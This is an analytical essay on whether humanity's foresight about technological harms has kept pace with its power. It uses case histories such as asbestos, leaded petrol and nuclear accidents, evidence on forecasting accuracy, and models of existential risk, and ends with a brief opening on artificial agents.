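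European chemicals law shows how much such rules can matter. From 1981, companies had to test new chemicals before selling them, but roughly 100,000 substances already on the market were largely exempt. Nobody knew much about many of these, although chemists knew how to test them. In 2007 a new law began to require safety data for both old and new substances. Neither Jonas's explanation nor Perrow's accounts for the missing data, because the science existed and the obstacle was a rule that legislators could change.

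However, more research does not always settle matters. Beck expects it both to reveal dangers that people had missed and to supply every side with arguments. A company accused of pollution can hire its own scientists, and the nuclear industry can emphasise climate change to make its risks look smaller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The two bodies used partly different studies and asked different questions. The cancer agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the food authority also considers how much of it people consume. A gardener who read both reports would know far more about glyphosate but might still not know whether to use it.

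## Harms learned too late and warnings set aside

Beck thinks institutions influence how much people know about a danger. Institutions also decide what to do about known dangers, and they can fail at either task. The British scholar David Collingridge combined the two problems in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

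To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on they face a problem of foresight because they don't know the harms, and by the time they do, they face a problem of control because they can no longer change the technology. Similarly, a couple planning a kitchen can put the sink anywhere but don't yet know where they will want it. After a year of cooking they know, but moving the sink would mean digging up the floor.

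*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how a technology attracts groups that have an interest in keeping it and that obstruct efforts to control it.

Collingridge worded the first half of the dilemma in two ways. The stronger version is that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early on. The weaker version, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, is that not enough can be known "to warrant controlling its development". The weaker version is easier to defend, but it depends on how much knowledge people demand before they act. If officials insist on proof, even very good early forecasts will nearly always fall short.

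Distinguishing harms learned too late from warnings set aside requires histories of what people knew and when. The European Environment Agency collected fourteen such histories in a 2001 report and added more in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Asbestos and leaded petrol are among the best-documented cases.

### Asbestos

Large-scale mining of asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were using it in more than a hundred products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, officials ignored her report and those of two later inspectors, though nobody had refuted them.

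In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that everyone else from his first workroom had died at about 30. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the man's story. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

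In 1930, two British inspectors published strong evidence of harm from a survey of 363 asbestos workers. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, affected 66 per cent of those employed for twenty years or more and none of those employed for less than four. The next year, the government introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people such as insulation workers. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

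The link with cancer took longer to establish. In 1932 an investigator told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three workers who had both asbestosis and cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company, Turner Brothers, had asked him to do the study, and its directors then tried to suppress it. Germany had been compensating workers for asbestos-related lung cancer since 1943, but Britain did not start until the 1980s.

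In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of 47 patients, all but two had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, but it took about forty years to appear.

Delays like this are an obstacle to foresight. Suppose a factory installs better fans in 1935. Lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to develop, so nobody can measure the risk at the new dust level until the late 1950s. By then the factory has even better fans, and the manager can say that the figures reflect worse conditions in the past. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray's reassurance in 1906 is an early example. Healthy survivors also mislead people about the risk. When Gee visited asbestos factories in the 1980s, workers pointed to the pensioners who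 came to the annual party, a group that excluded everyone who had died of asbestos disease.

The three diseases therefore belong in different categories. Asbestosis was a disregarded consequence from 1898. Lung cancer was unforeseen until the 1930s but probably foreseeable, because the long-term surveys that could have revealed it were already possible. Mesothelioma was almost certainly unforeseeable in 1898, when hardly anyone had worked with asbestos for long enough to develop it. It probably became foreseeable before 1960, since researchers later found 76 cases in one London hospital's records from 1917 to 1964. Most experts accepted its link to asbestos by 1964, and after that mesothelioma was a disregarded consequence too. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, instead of in 1993, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands by 2030.

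Stricter dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers asbestos caused, even though nobody had predicted them. Acting to prevent a foreseeable harm can therefore also reduce harms that nobody could have foreseen.

Collingridge's point about control also holds in part. Builders put asbestos into so many buildings that removing it safely will cost billions. But substitutes existed early, and many American oil refineries were using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s. Asbestos remained cheaper because its makers did not pay most of the cost of the illnesses it caused, and industry cartels held the substitutes back.

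### Leaded petrol

Before he turned to refrigerators, Thomas Midgley discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in car engines. The warnings about lead came early, unlike those about his later refrigerant. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, though without experimental data. He was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

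In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of each other, and New York State banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. At the conference Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

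Sales stopped while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided that the government regulated the fuel. But it warned that longer exposure or wider use might prove more dangerous, and urged the government to continue the research. Jonas later called for this kind of candour about ignorance. The Public Health Service never did the research, and for the next forty years industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

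The industry's main expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in people who did not work with it, including farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that this amount was natural and therefore harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken widespread contamination for a natural level of lead. Patterson and his colleagues used evidence such as old ice from Greenland to show that people now carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQs. Needleman co-wrote the agency's chapter, so he is not neutral about his own study. However, a later analysis of seven groups of children also found that low levels of lead reduced IQ.

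The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a reduction in the lead content of petrol in 1973. Its medical officers were worried about health, and lead also ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors planned to fit to meet new pollution rules. Manufacturers of lead additives challenged the order in court and lost. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 by 2000.

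| Harm | First credible warning | First strong evidence | End of use | Years from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis (Britain) | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 | 101 |
| Lung cancer from asbestos (Britain) | 1932 | 1955 | 1999 | 67 |
| Mesothelioma (Britain) | 1940s | 1960 | 1999 | about 55 |
| Lead from petrol (United States) | 1922 | 1979 | 1995 | 73 |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the delays, because effective restrictions came before use ended completely. Britain tightened its asbestos rules several times in the 1980s, and the amount of lead in American petrol fell by 73 per cent between 1975 and 1984.

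Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's dilemma badly. In 1925 change was still easy, and several experts had foreseen the need for it. Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the blend there. Removing lead later cost less than opponents claimed. A 1973 industry advertisement said it would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the Environmental Protection Agency estimated 30,000. In Germany, the economic cost seems to have been insignificant.

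Henderson had foreseen slow, widespread poisoning, so most of this harm had been predicted and disregarded, although the effect of very small amounts of lead on IQ was unforeseen. Officials could say in their defence that the experts disagreed, but some of the disagreement was not about the facts. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and a paid consultant to Ethyl, told the conference that the fuel was safe. A week earlier he had written privately that he shared a colleague's concerns about lead but feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

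### How often warnings are wrong

Asbestos and leaded petrol are famous because the warnings about them proved right, but officials hear many warnings, so these two cases don't show that governments should act on every one. The agency's 2001 case studies all covered dangers that people had warned of and nobody had acted on in time. The agency tried to judge decisions by what was known at the time, but this does not correct for how it chose the cases. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency also looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found no example strong enough to include.

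A collection like this can show how people set warnings aside, but not what share of all warnings deserved action or what share of harms came without warning. A harm that nobody predicted in time is unlikely to be chosen for a report about early warnings. The 2001 report did include a chapter on chlorofluorocarbons, which had been used for decades before the first warning about them.

The second volume tried to fill part of this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as false only if it met two conditions:

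- the authorities had introduced regulations because they suspected a risk
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist

Of 88 supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed, only four qualified: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a leaf disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest were excluded for other reasons, for example because nobody had introduced regulations. Hansen and Tickner concluded that people worry too much about false alarms.

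Four out of 88 is a small number for a list of cases that critics had picked as false alarms, but the definition kept it down. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a bad prediction, but it didn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. It should count when judging how good foresight is. If all the unsettled cases also proved false, the share would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

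In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for calling highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. He argued that the researchers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, which could make false alarms look rarer than they are.

Even if all 88 cases were sorted perfectly, they would not show how often warnings are wrong. Someone would need to list warnings as people made them and check years later which had come true. Without such a list, it is hard to blame an official for ignoring a single inspector's report in 1898, though much easier to blame those who failed to enforce the asbestos rules after the 1930 survey.

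### ExxonMobil's forecasts

Climate forecasts are easier to check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared temperature projections with what later happened. The oil company's scientists had reported these projections in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate. On average, the scientists projected about 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to the actual rate.

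The researchers also gave each projection a skill score. If P is the projected rate of warming and O the observed rate, the score is roughly

S = 1 − |P − O| / O

The company's projections scored an average of 72 per cent, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100 per cent and a forecast of no warming scores zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, for example, a forecast of 0.25°C scores 75 per cent.

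In public, Exxon's leaders stressed the uncertainty. In 1997 Lee Raymond, then the company's chairman, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. He also said that waiting another twenty years to act would probably not significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it knew about climate change and misled the public. Nobody could calculate these skill scores in the 1980s, when managers had only a range of forecasts and no way to know which would prove right. Some of the projections came from outside researchers, and the company's scientists published some of their own work. Governments therefore had similar forecasts, which makes it even harder to blame the lack of action on a lack of foresight.

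Better forecasts would probably have changed little. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a score of 72 per cent means an error of about 0.06°C. Without that error, the company would still have earned money from oil immediately, while other people would have borne most of the harm later.

Some apparent failures of foresight are therefore failures to act on warnings. Better prediction can help when people are waiting for evidence, as the British government seems to have been before the 1930 asbestos survey, but it would not have made inspectors enforce the rules that followed or given an oil company a reason to sell less oil.

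The damage from disregarded warnings can still grow with technological power. Turner Brothers mainly endangered its workers, its customers and people who lived near its factories, while burning oil warms the whole planet. But in such cases power has outgrown people's willingness to restrain it, whereas Jonas claimed that it had outgrown their ability to predict its effects.

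## Whether prediction and safety have kept pace with power

ExxonMobil's climate forecasts became famous because the stakes turned out to be high. A fair test of foresight also has to include more ordinary forecasts. Nobody goes back to check most of these, though weather forecasters check theirs every day.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters' standard test uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five kilometres up, where the winds steer much of the weather below. Forecasters predict how far this height will depart from normal at each place, then correlate the predicted departures with the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent. A forecast above 60 per cent is useful, and one above 80 per cent is very accurate.

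*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) gives the same rate and says a one-week forecast is as accurate as a three-day forecast was in 1980. The biggest gains came from better ways to represent small-scale processes such as clouds, estimate the current state of the atmosphere from satellite data, and run many slightly different forecasts to see how far they diverge.

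Those forecasts come from the equations of physics. More recently, researchers have built AI models that learn to forecast from decades of past weather. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its model GraphCast had beaten the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional model, began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

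A model that learns from the past may struggle with events that have no precedent, which is a testable form of Jonas's worry about experience. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of category 3 or above from the training data of an AI weather model. The model still forecast ordinary weather well, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there because it could apply what it had learned from strong cyclones in other basins.

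These gains show that foresight can improve for decades when forecasters understand the physics and learn within days whether they were right. They don't answer Jonas, because technology affects the weather only slightly and indirectly. Bauer and colleagues also expect reliable predictions of dangerous weather to be limited to about one or two weeks ahead, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast unreliable.

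### Predictions about side effects

Climate scientists wait much longer to find out whether their projections were right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed from each one's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection passed if uncertainty in the figures could explain the gap between the projected and observed trends, using a 95 per cent confidence interval. Ten passed, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

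Each projection combines two predictions, one about what people will emit and one about how strongly the climate will respond. To test the response separately, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that human activities cause the planet to absorb:

response = F × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing over the same period, and F is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The result is the warming expected from that doubling. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

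The scientists did worse at predicting the forcing, which depends on what people emit. Only about nine of the 17 projections had it within the range of what happened. Jonas had said that human beings are full of surprises, and here their emissions were harder to predict than the atmosphere. A few of the early projections were also partly lucky. Their models warmed too quickly because they left out the time the oceans take to heat up, but they left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide too, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled out.

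Warming is a slow, global side effect of burning fuel, the kind of effect that Jonas thought people could not predict, so these forecasts are good evidence against the strongest version of his claim. However, global average temperature is one of the easier things to predict about a changing climate. It is much harder to predict what will happen to rainfall in one valley, which is what a farmer wants to know.

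Predictions about local side effects have a poorer record. Developers in many countries have to submit an environmental impact statement before they build a mine or a port. In 1991 Ralf Buckley published a national audit of these statements in Australia, comparing their numerical predictions with later monitoring results. He scored accuracy by the ratio between the predicted and actual impacts, so a prediction of half or twice the true figure would score 50 per cent. The average was 44 per cent. Predictions averaged 53 per cent when the impact was no worse than expected and 33 per cent when it was worse.

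Buckley could test only a small minority of statements, because many made vague predictions, such as that an impact would be "minor", and often nobody had measured the result. This may explain much of the difference from weather forecasting. A weather forecaster learns of an error within a day, but a consultant who underestimates the dust from a mine has usually moved on to another project by the time the effects appear.

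### Predictions about inventions

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of the list, based on a panel's judgement of which innovations had arrived in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. The list included two-way pocket phones, which had arrived, as well as human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night, which had not.

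A later study by Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) compared technology forecasts by method and time span. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future. Expert forecasts were relatively accurate about whether something would happen, while forecasts from numerical methods were more accurate about when.

These studies concern the direct effects of technology, or what it would let people do. A forecaster in 1967 could correctly predict pocket phones without foreseeing how they would affect family dinners. If anything, Jonas would predict this pattern of success with direct effects and failure with side effects. But the studies use such different scores that subtracting one from another would not measure the gap between power and foresight.

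All such audits also miss effects that nobody thought to predict. If a mine poisoned a spring that its impact statement never mentioned, Buckley would have had no prediction to score. Records of accidents and deaths, by contrast, include harm whether or not anyone predicted it.

### Safer flights and fewer disaster deaths

Commercial flying has become much safer while aircraft have become larger and far more numerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres (2024) calculated that accidents and attacks killed about one passenger for every 350,000 who boarded between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights.

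Deaths vary from year to year. A single Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people, slightly more than had died on board in all the accidents of 2024. But the number of people one air accident can kill is limited. The deadliest in history, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Because even the worst accident is only a few times as deadly as an ordinary crash of a full airliner, a falling accident rate is strong evidence that flying has become less dangerous.

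Deaths from natural disasters have also fallen, from an average of roughly half a million a year in the 1920s and 1930s to about 40,000–50,000 a year recently, according to the international database that Our World in Data uses. The world's population has quadrupled since then, so the average person's risk has fallen by a factor of about forty. Better forecasts are part of the reason. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 a comparably strong one killed fewer than 5,000, because volunteers spread the warning and people could go to concrete shelters.

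The figures mainly show how well technology protects people from nature, because most of these disasters are not side effects of technology. They are also less reliable than they seem, because early records are incomplete and a few catastrophes dominate the averages. The Chinese floods of 1931 may have killed more people than all the floods of the past fifty years. A similar flood next year would greatly raise the recent average.

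### When a few events do most of the damage

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. A common example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1 unit, the probability that an accident does more than x units of damage is

P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

The tail index α describes how quickly large losses become rare. The lower it is, the heavier the tail. For α = 1.1, the median loss, which half of all accidents exceed, is

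2^(1/α) = 2^(1/1.1) ≈ 1.9

The mean loss is much higher:

α / (α − 1) = 1.1 / 0.1 = 11

About 93 per cent of accidents are therefore smaller than the average accident. If the index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average of past losses never stabilises, because sooner or later an accident is large enough to push it up again.

Suppose an industry used to have ten accidents a year with a tail index of 2, which gives a mean loss of 2 units per accident and an expected loss of 20 units a year. After reforms, it has only four accidents a year, but the tail index has fallen to 1.1, so the mean loss has risen to 11 units and the expected loss to 44. The industry can truthfully report that it has cut accidents by 60 per cent, although its expected loss has more than doubled.

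Its managers might not notice for years. With an index of 1.1, accidents that do more than 100 units of damage account for about 63 per cent of the expected loss. But only about one accident in 160 is that large, so a record of twenty accidents has an 88 per cent chance of including none of them. Anyone judging the danger by such a record will usually think the industry is much safer than it is.

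### Nuclear accidents

Something like this may have happened to nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The cost of each accident includes expenses such as repairs, evacuation and lost electricity, plus $6 million per death. The main calculations use only accidents costing at least $20 million in 2013 dollars, because smaller ones often go unreported.

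The number of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and levelled off after Chernobyl. By 2015 Wheatley and colleagues expected two to three a year for every thousand reactors, or about one a year worldwide. The median loss per accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

Over the same period, the tail of the loss distribution became heavier. Losses since 1980 fit a Pareto distribution with an index of about 0.55, which has an infinite mean. The Fukushima disaster caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that a share this large corresponds to an index of only 0.4.

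Losses are finite because there is a limited amount on Earth to destroy, but with a tail this heavy, the expected loss depends mostly on how bad one thinks an accident can get. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was the worst possible accident, and $5.5 billion if an accident could do ten times as much damage. They mention New York and Zurich, which both had nuclear plants operating fairly close by in 2015.

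They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. The data, with 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 afterwards, are too thin to establish this, though Perrow would find it easy to believe. The median would also have fallen if companies had become more willing to report small accidents. And there were few reactors before the 1970s, so a disaster as rare as Fukushima was less likely then.

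The largest releases of radiation provide some further evidence. Wheatley and colleagues had usable figures for only 15 releases, but four were far larger than the pattern of the others would suggest. They call such outliers "dragon-kings" and think that, past a certain point, failures may set off others until nobody can control the accident.

The nuclear industry also makes its own forecasts using probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability of each. Wheatley and colleagues report that studies of actual accidents have almost always found these estimates far too low. Specialists in the method reply that many of the analyses cover only failures that begin inside the plant during normal operation. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but an accident whose cause was not on the list is still a failure of foresight.

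Wheatley and colleagues used their model to estimate a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and of one at least as costly as Fukushima within fifty. They stressed that these estimates were extremely uncertain. No reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island is known to have happened in the following decade, but the model gave that outcome an even chance, so it is a weak test of the estimate. The estimates also don't show that nuclear power is worse than coal, because coal pollution does steady damage that hardly appears in lists of accidents.

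### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people worried too much about foresight. He thought nobody can know in advance which technologies will be dangerous, so people have to discover safety by trial and error. He objected to rules that allow a trial only after someone proves it will do no harm. Such rules prevent people from learning, and they also block improvements, because a technology often removes one danger and creates another, as Midgley's refrigerant did.

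Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer. Wealth pays for hospitals, strong buildings and spare supplies, which help in emergencies that nobody has predicted. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake killed 63 people in northern California in 1989, and a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 in Haiti in 2010. Nobody had predicted the date of either one. Distance from the fault and time of day explain some of the difference in deaths, but most of it came from California's stronger buildings.

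This is a serious reply to Jonas because it offers a way to be safe without better foresight. If people get better at absorbing surprises, harm can shrink even as the gap between power and foresight widens. The figures for disaster deaths fit this view well, as do those for aviation, where investigators study each crash and manufacturers correct the fault in other aircraft.

But trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it reasonably soon, connect it with its cause and can still change course. Air crashes meet all of these conditions. Asbestos met the first but failed the second badly, because its cancers took so long to appear. CFCs came close to failing the last, because they remain in the air long after people stop making them.

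Wildavsky's answer was to run many small, separate trials, so that no single error could do too much harm. This is good advice for a new drug or a new kind of bridge, but it doesn't help with a technology that spreads around the world before its effects appear, or with one whose first failure could leave no one alive to learn from it.

### Whether richer societies would buy enough safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply an economic version of the optimists' case to such disasters. They consider existential catastrophes, which would either wipe out humanity or permanently destroy human welfare to an equivalent degree. If X is the yearly risk added up over the whole future, the probability of never having such a catastrophe is

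S = e^(−X)

If the yearly risk stays at one in a thousand forever, X is infinite and S is zero. So a society that stopped developing technology today but kept its nuclear weapons would not be safe in the long run. It could survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk fell towards zero quickly enough.

In their main model, the risk rises with technology but people can pay to reduce it. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and let x be the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

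δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. The exponent α sets how strongly technology increases the risk, and has nothing to do with the tail index above. The exponent β sets how strongly restraint reduces it.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 2, and that technology doubles while people keep their consumption at its old level. They now consume half of what they could, so x halves. Doubling A multiplies the risk by 2 and halving x multiplies it by ¼, so the risk halves. With α = 2 and β = 1, the same decision would double the risk, even though people spent all their new wealth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, because otherwise people could escape catastrophe only by letting their consumption shrink towards zero.

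In the model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. In a poor society, an extra meal matters a great deal and the future is worth less, so the planner accepts new risks. In a rich society, another car or holiday adds little to people's lives, and they have more to lose. As the society grows richer, the planner therefore gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

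Whether the risk falls quickly enough for long-term survival depends on how rapidly extra consumption loses its value. The model represents this rate by γ, where doubling consumption makes an additional pound worth 2^γ times less. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if γ is above 1, but catastrophe is eventually certain if γ is 1 or less, even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a common estimate in economics, and choose the other values so that the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year now and begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65 per cent. Moving technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would reach the safer period sooner. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real risk.

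Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that bad policy could reverse the result. Their model also assumes that the planner knows the formula for δ, which matters even more for Jonas's thesis. A planner who knows how risky each technology is, and how much each precaution would help, already has the foresight that Jonas thinks people lack. The model shows that wealth can make people more willing to pay for protection, but it does not show that they would know which dangers to protect themselves from.

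Also, no one in the real world makes this decision for everyone. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, one commenter objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Aschenbrenner had already warned in that draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth increases the risk strongly enough and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

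### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far because they "have just been lucky", not because they were cautious.

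Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before they investigated. If bombs had been easy to make, a tiny murderous minority could have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. The conditions that would have to change are weak policing, weak global governance and a wide variety of human motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it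 would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If Bostrom is right, wealth offers little protection. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can make everyone consume less and take more care, but in Bostrom's scenario a country could spend half its income on safety and one angry student could still destroy its capital city. Someone could also invent a technology that destructive before governments were rich enough to want much safety.

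Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the urn as a case of "transition risk", which comes from discovering technologies rather than having them. If each discovery carries a fixed risk and nobody takes precautions, the speed of discovery doesn't change the total risk, because people draw the same balls either way. They could avoid the danger only by ending discovery. Bostrom thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster. He instead considers much stronger surveillance and global government, though both would bring dangers of their own.

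Most of Bostrom's scenarios do not depend on a failure of foresight. Everyone might know exactly what a homemade bomb would do and still be unable to stop people from building it. The exception is a technology with a flaw that nobody notices until it is too late. Bostrom illustrates this with two calculations from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million. The actual force was 15 million tons, because one form of lithium contributed to the explosion when they had assumed it would not. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

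The urn illustrates the thesis better than it supports it. Bostrom cannot know how many black balls the urn contains, and it may contain none, since nobody has drawn one yet. That record is not very reassuring either, because if one ball in a thousand were black, people would still have about a 37 per cent chance of drawing a thousand without finding one. The image also understates how much inventors can foresee. Teller's colleagues checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before anyone set one off, and in that case their check was good enough.

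### The four readings of the thesis

The number of unforeseen effects has probably risen, though nobody has counted them. People make far more substances and devices than they did a century ago, so foresight would have had to become almost perfect to keep the number constant.

There is no good evidence that a larger share of effects now goes unforeseen. Forecasts that researchers have tracked for decades, such as weather forecasts, have improved. The evidence is weakest for the side effects that Jonas cared about most. Buckley's audit gives one figure for one country. Researchers would have to repeat it every decade to find a trend, and they would also need to look for effects that the forecasters had never mentioned.

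Expected harm has clearly fallen in some areas. The risk of dying on a flight includes the risk from unforeseen accidents, so when the total falls to a thirty-ninth of its earlier level, the unforeseen part can have grown only slightly, if at all. This reasoning doesn't extend to nuclear power, engineered diseases or other technologies whose worst accidents could do more harm than all the rest combined. Their expected harm depends on events that have happened once or not at all, and nobody knows whether that harm has risen or fallen.

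The worst-case reading has the most support, though more from physics and biology than from accident statistics. Before the twentieth century, no inventor had to calculate whether an experiment would ignite the atmosphere. Even if scientists now make fewer mistakes in such calculations, a single mistake could do far more harm. A medieval gunner who misjudged his powder might have destroyed his cannon and killed himself. The scientists at Castle Bravo could predict an explosion much better than he could, but their mistake poisoned people more than a hundred kilometres away.

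## Which causes of the gap an artificial agent would inherit

Artificial agents are AI systems that pursue goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. A simple argument from the history of technology holds that they will cause harm they do not foresee, because human power outgrew human foresight and an artificial agent may one day have more power than people have now.

This is a weak induction, even for someone who accepts the claim about human beings. There is only one technological civilisation to learn from, and its episodes are not independent. Leaded petrol and CFCs look like separate lessons, but Midgley worked on both for General Motors within a decade, in a country where a company could sell a new chemical without first proving it safe. If n cases all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent cases:

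n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between surprises were 0.5, a figure made up for illustration, twenty surprises would provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, and 120 would provide about as much as 1.98. Collecting more stories about human inventions therefore soon adds little evidence.

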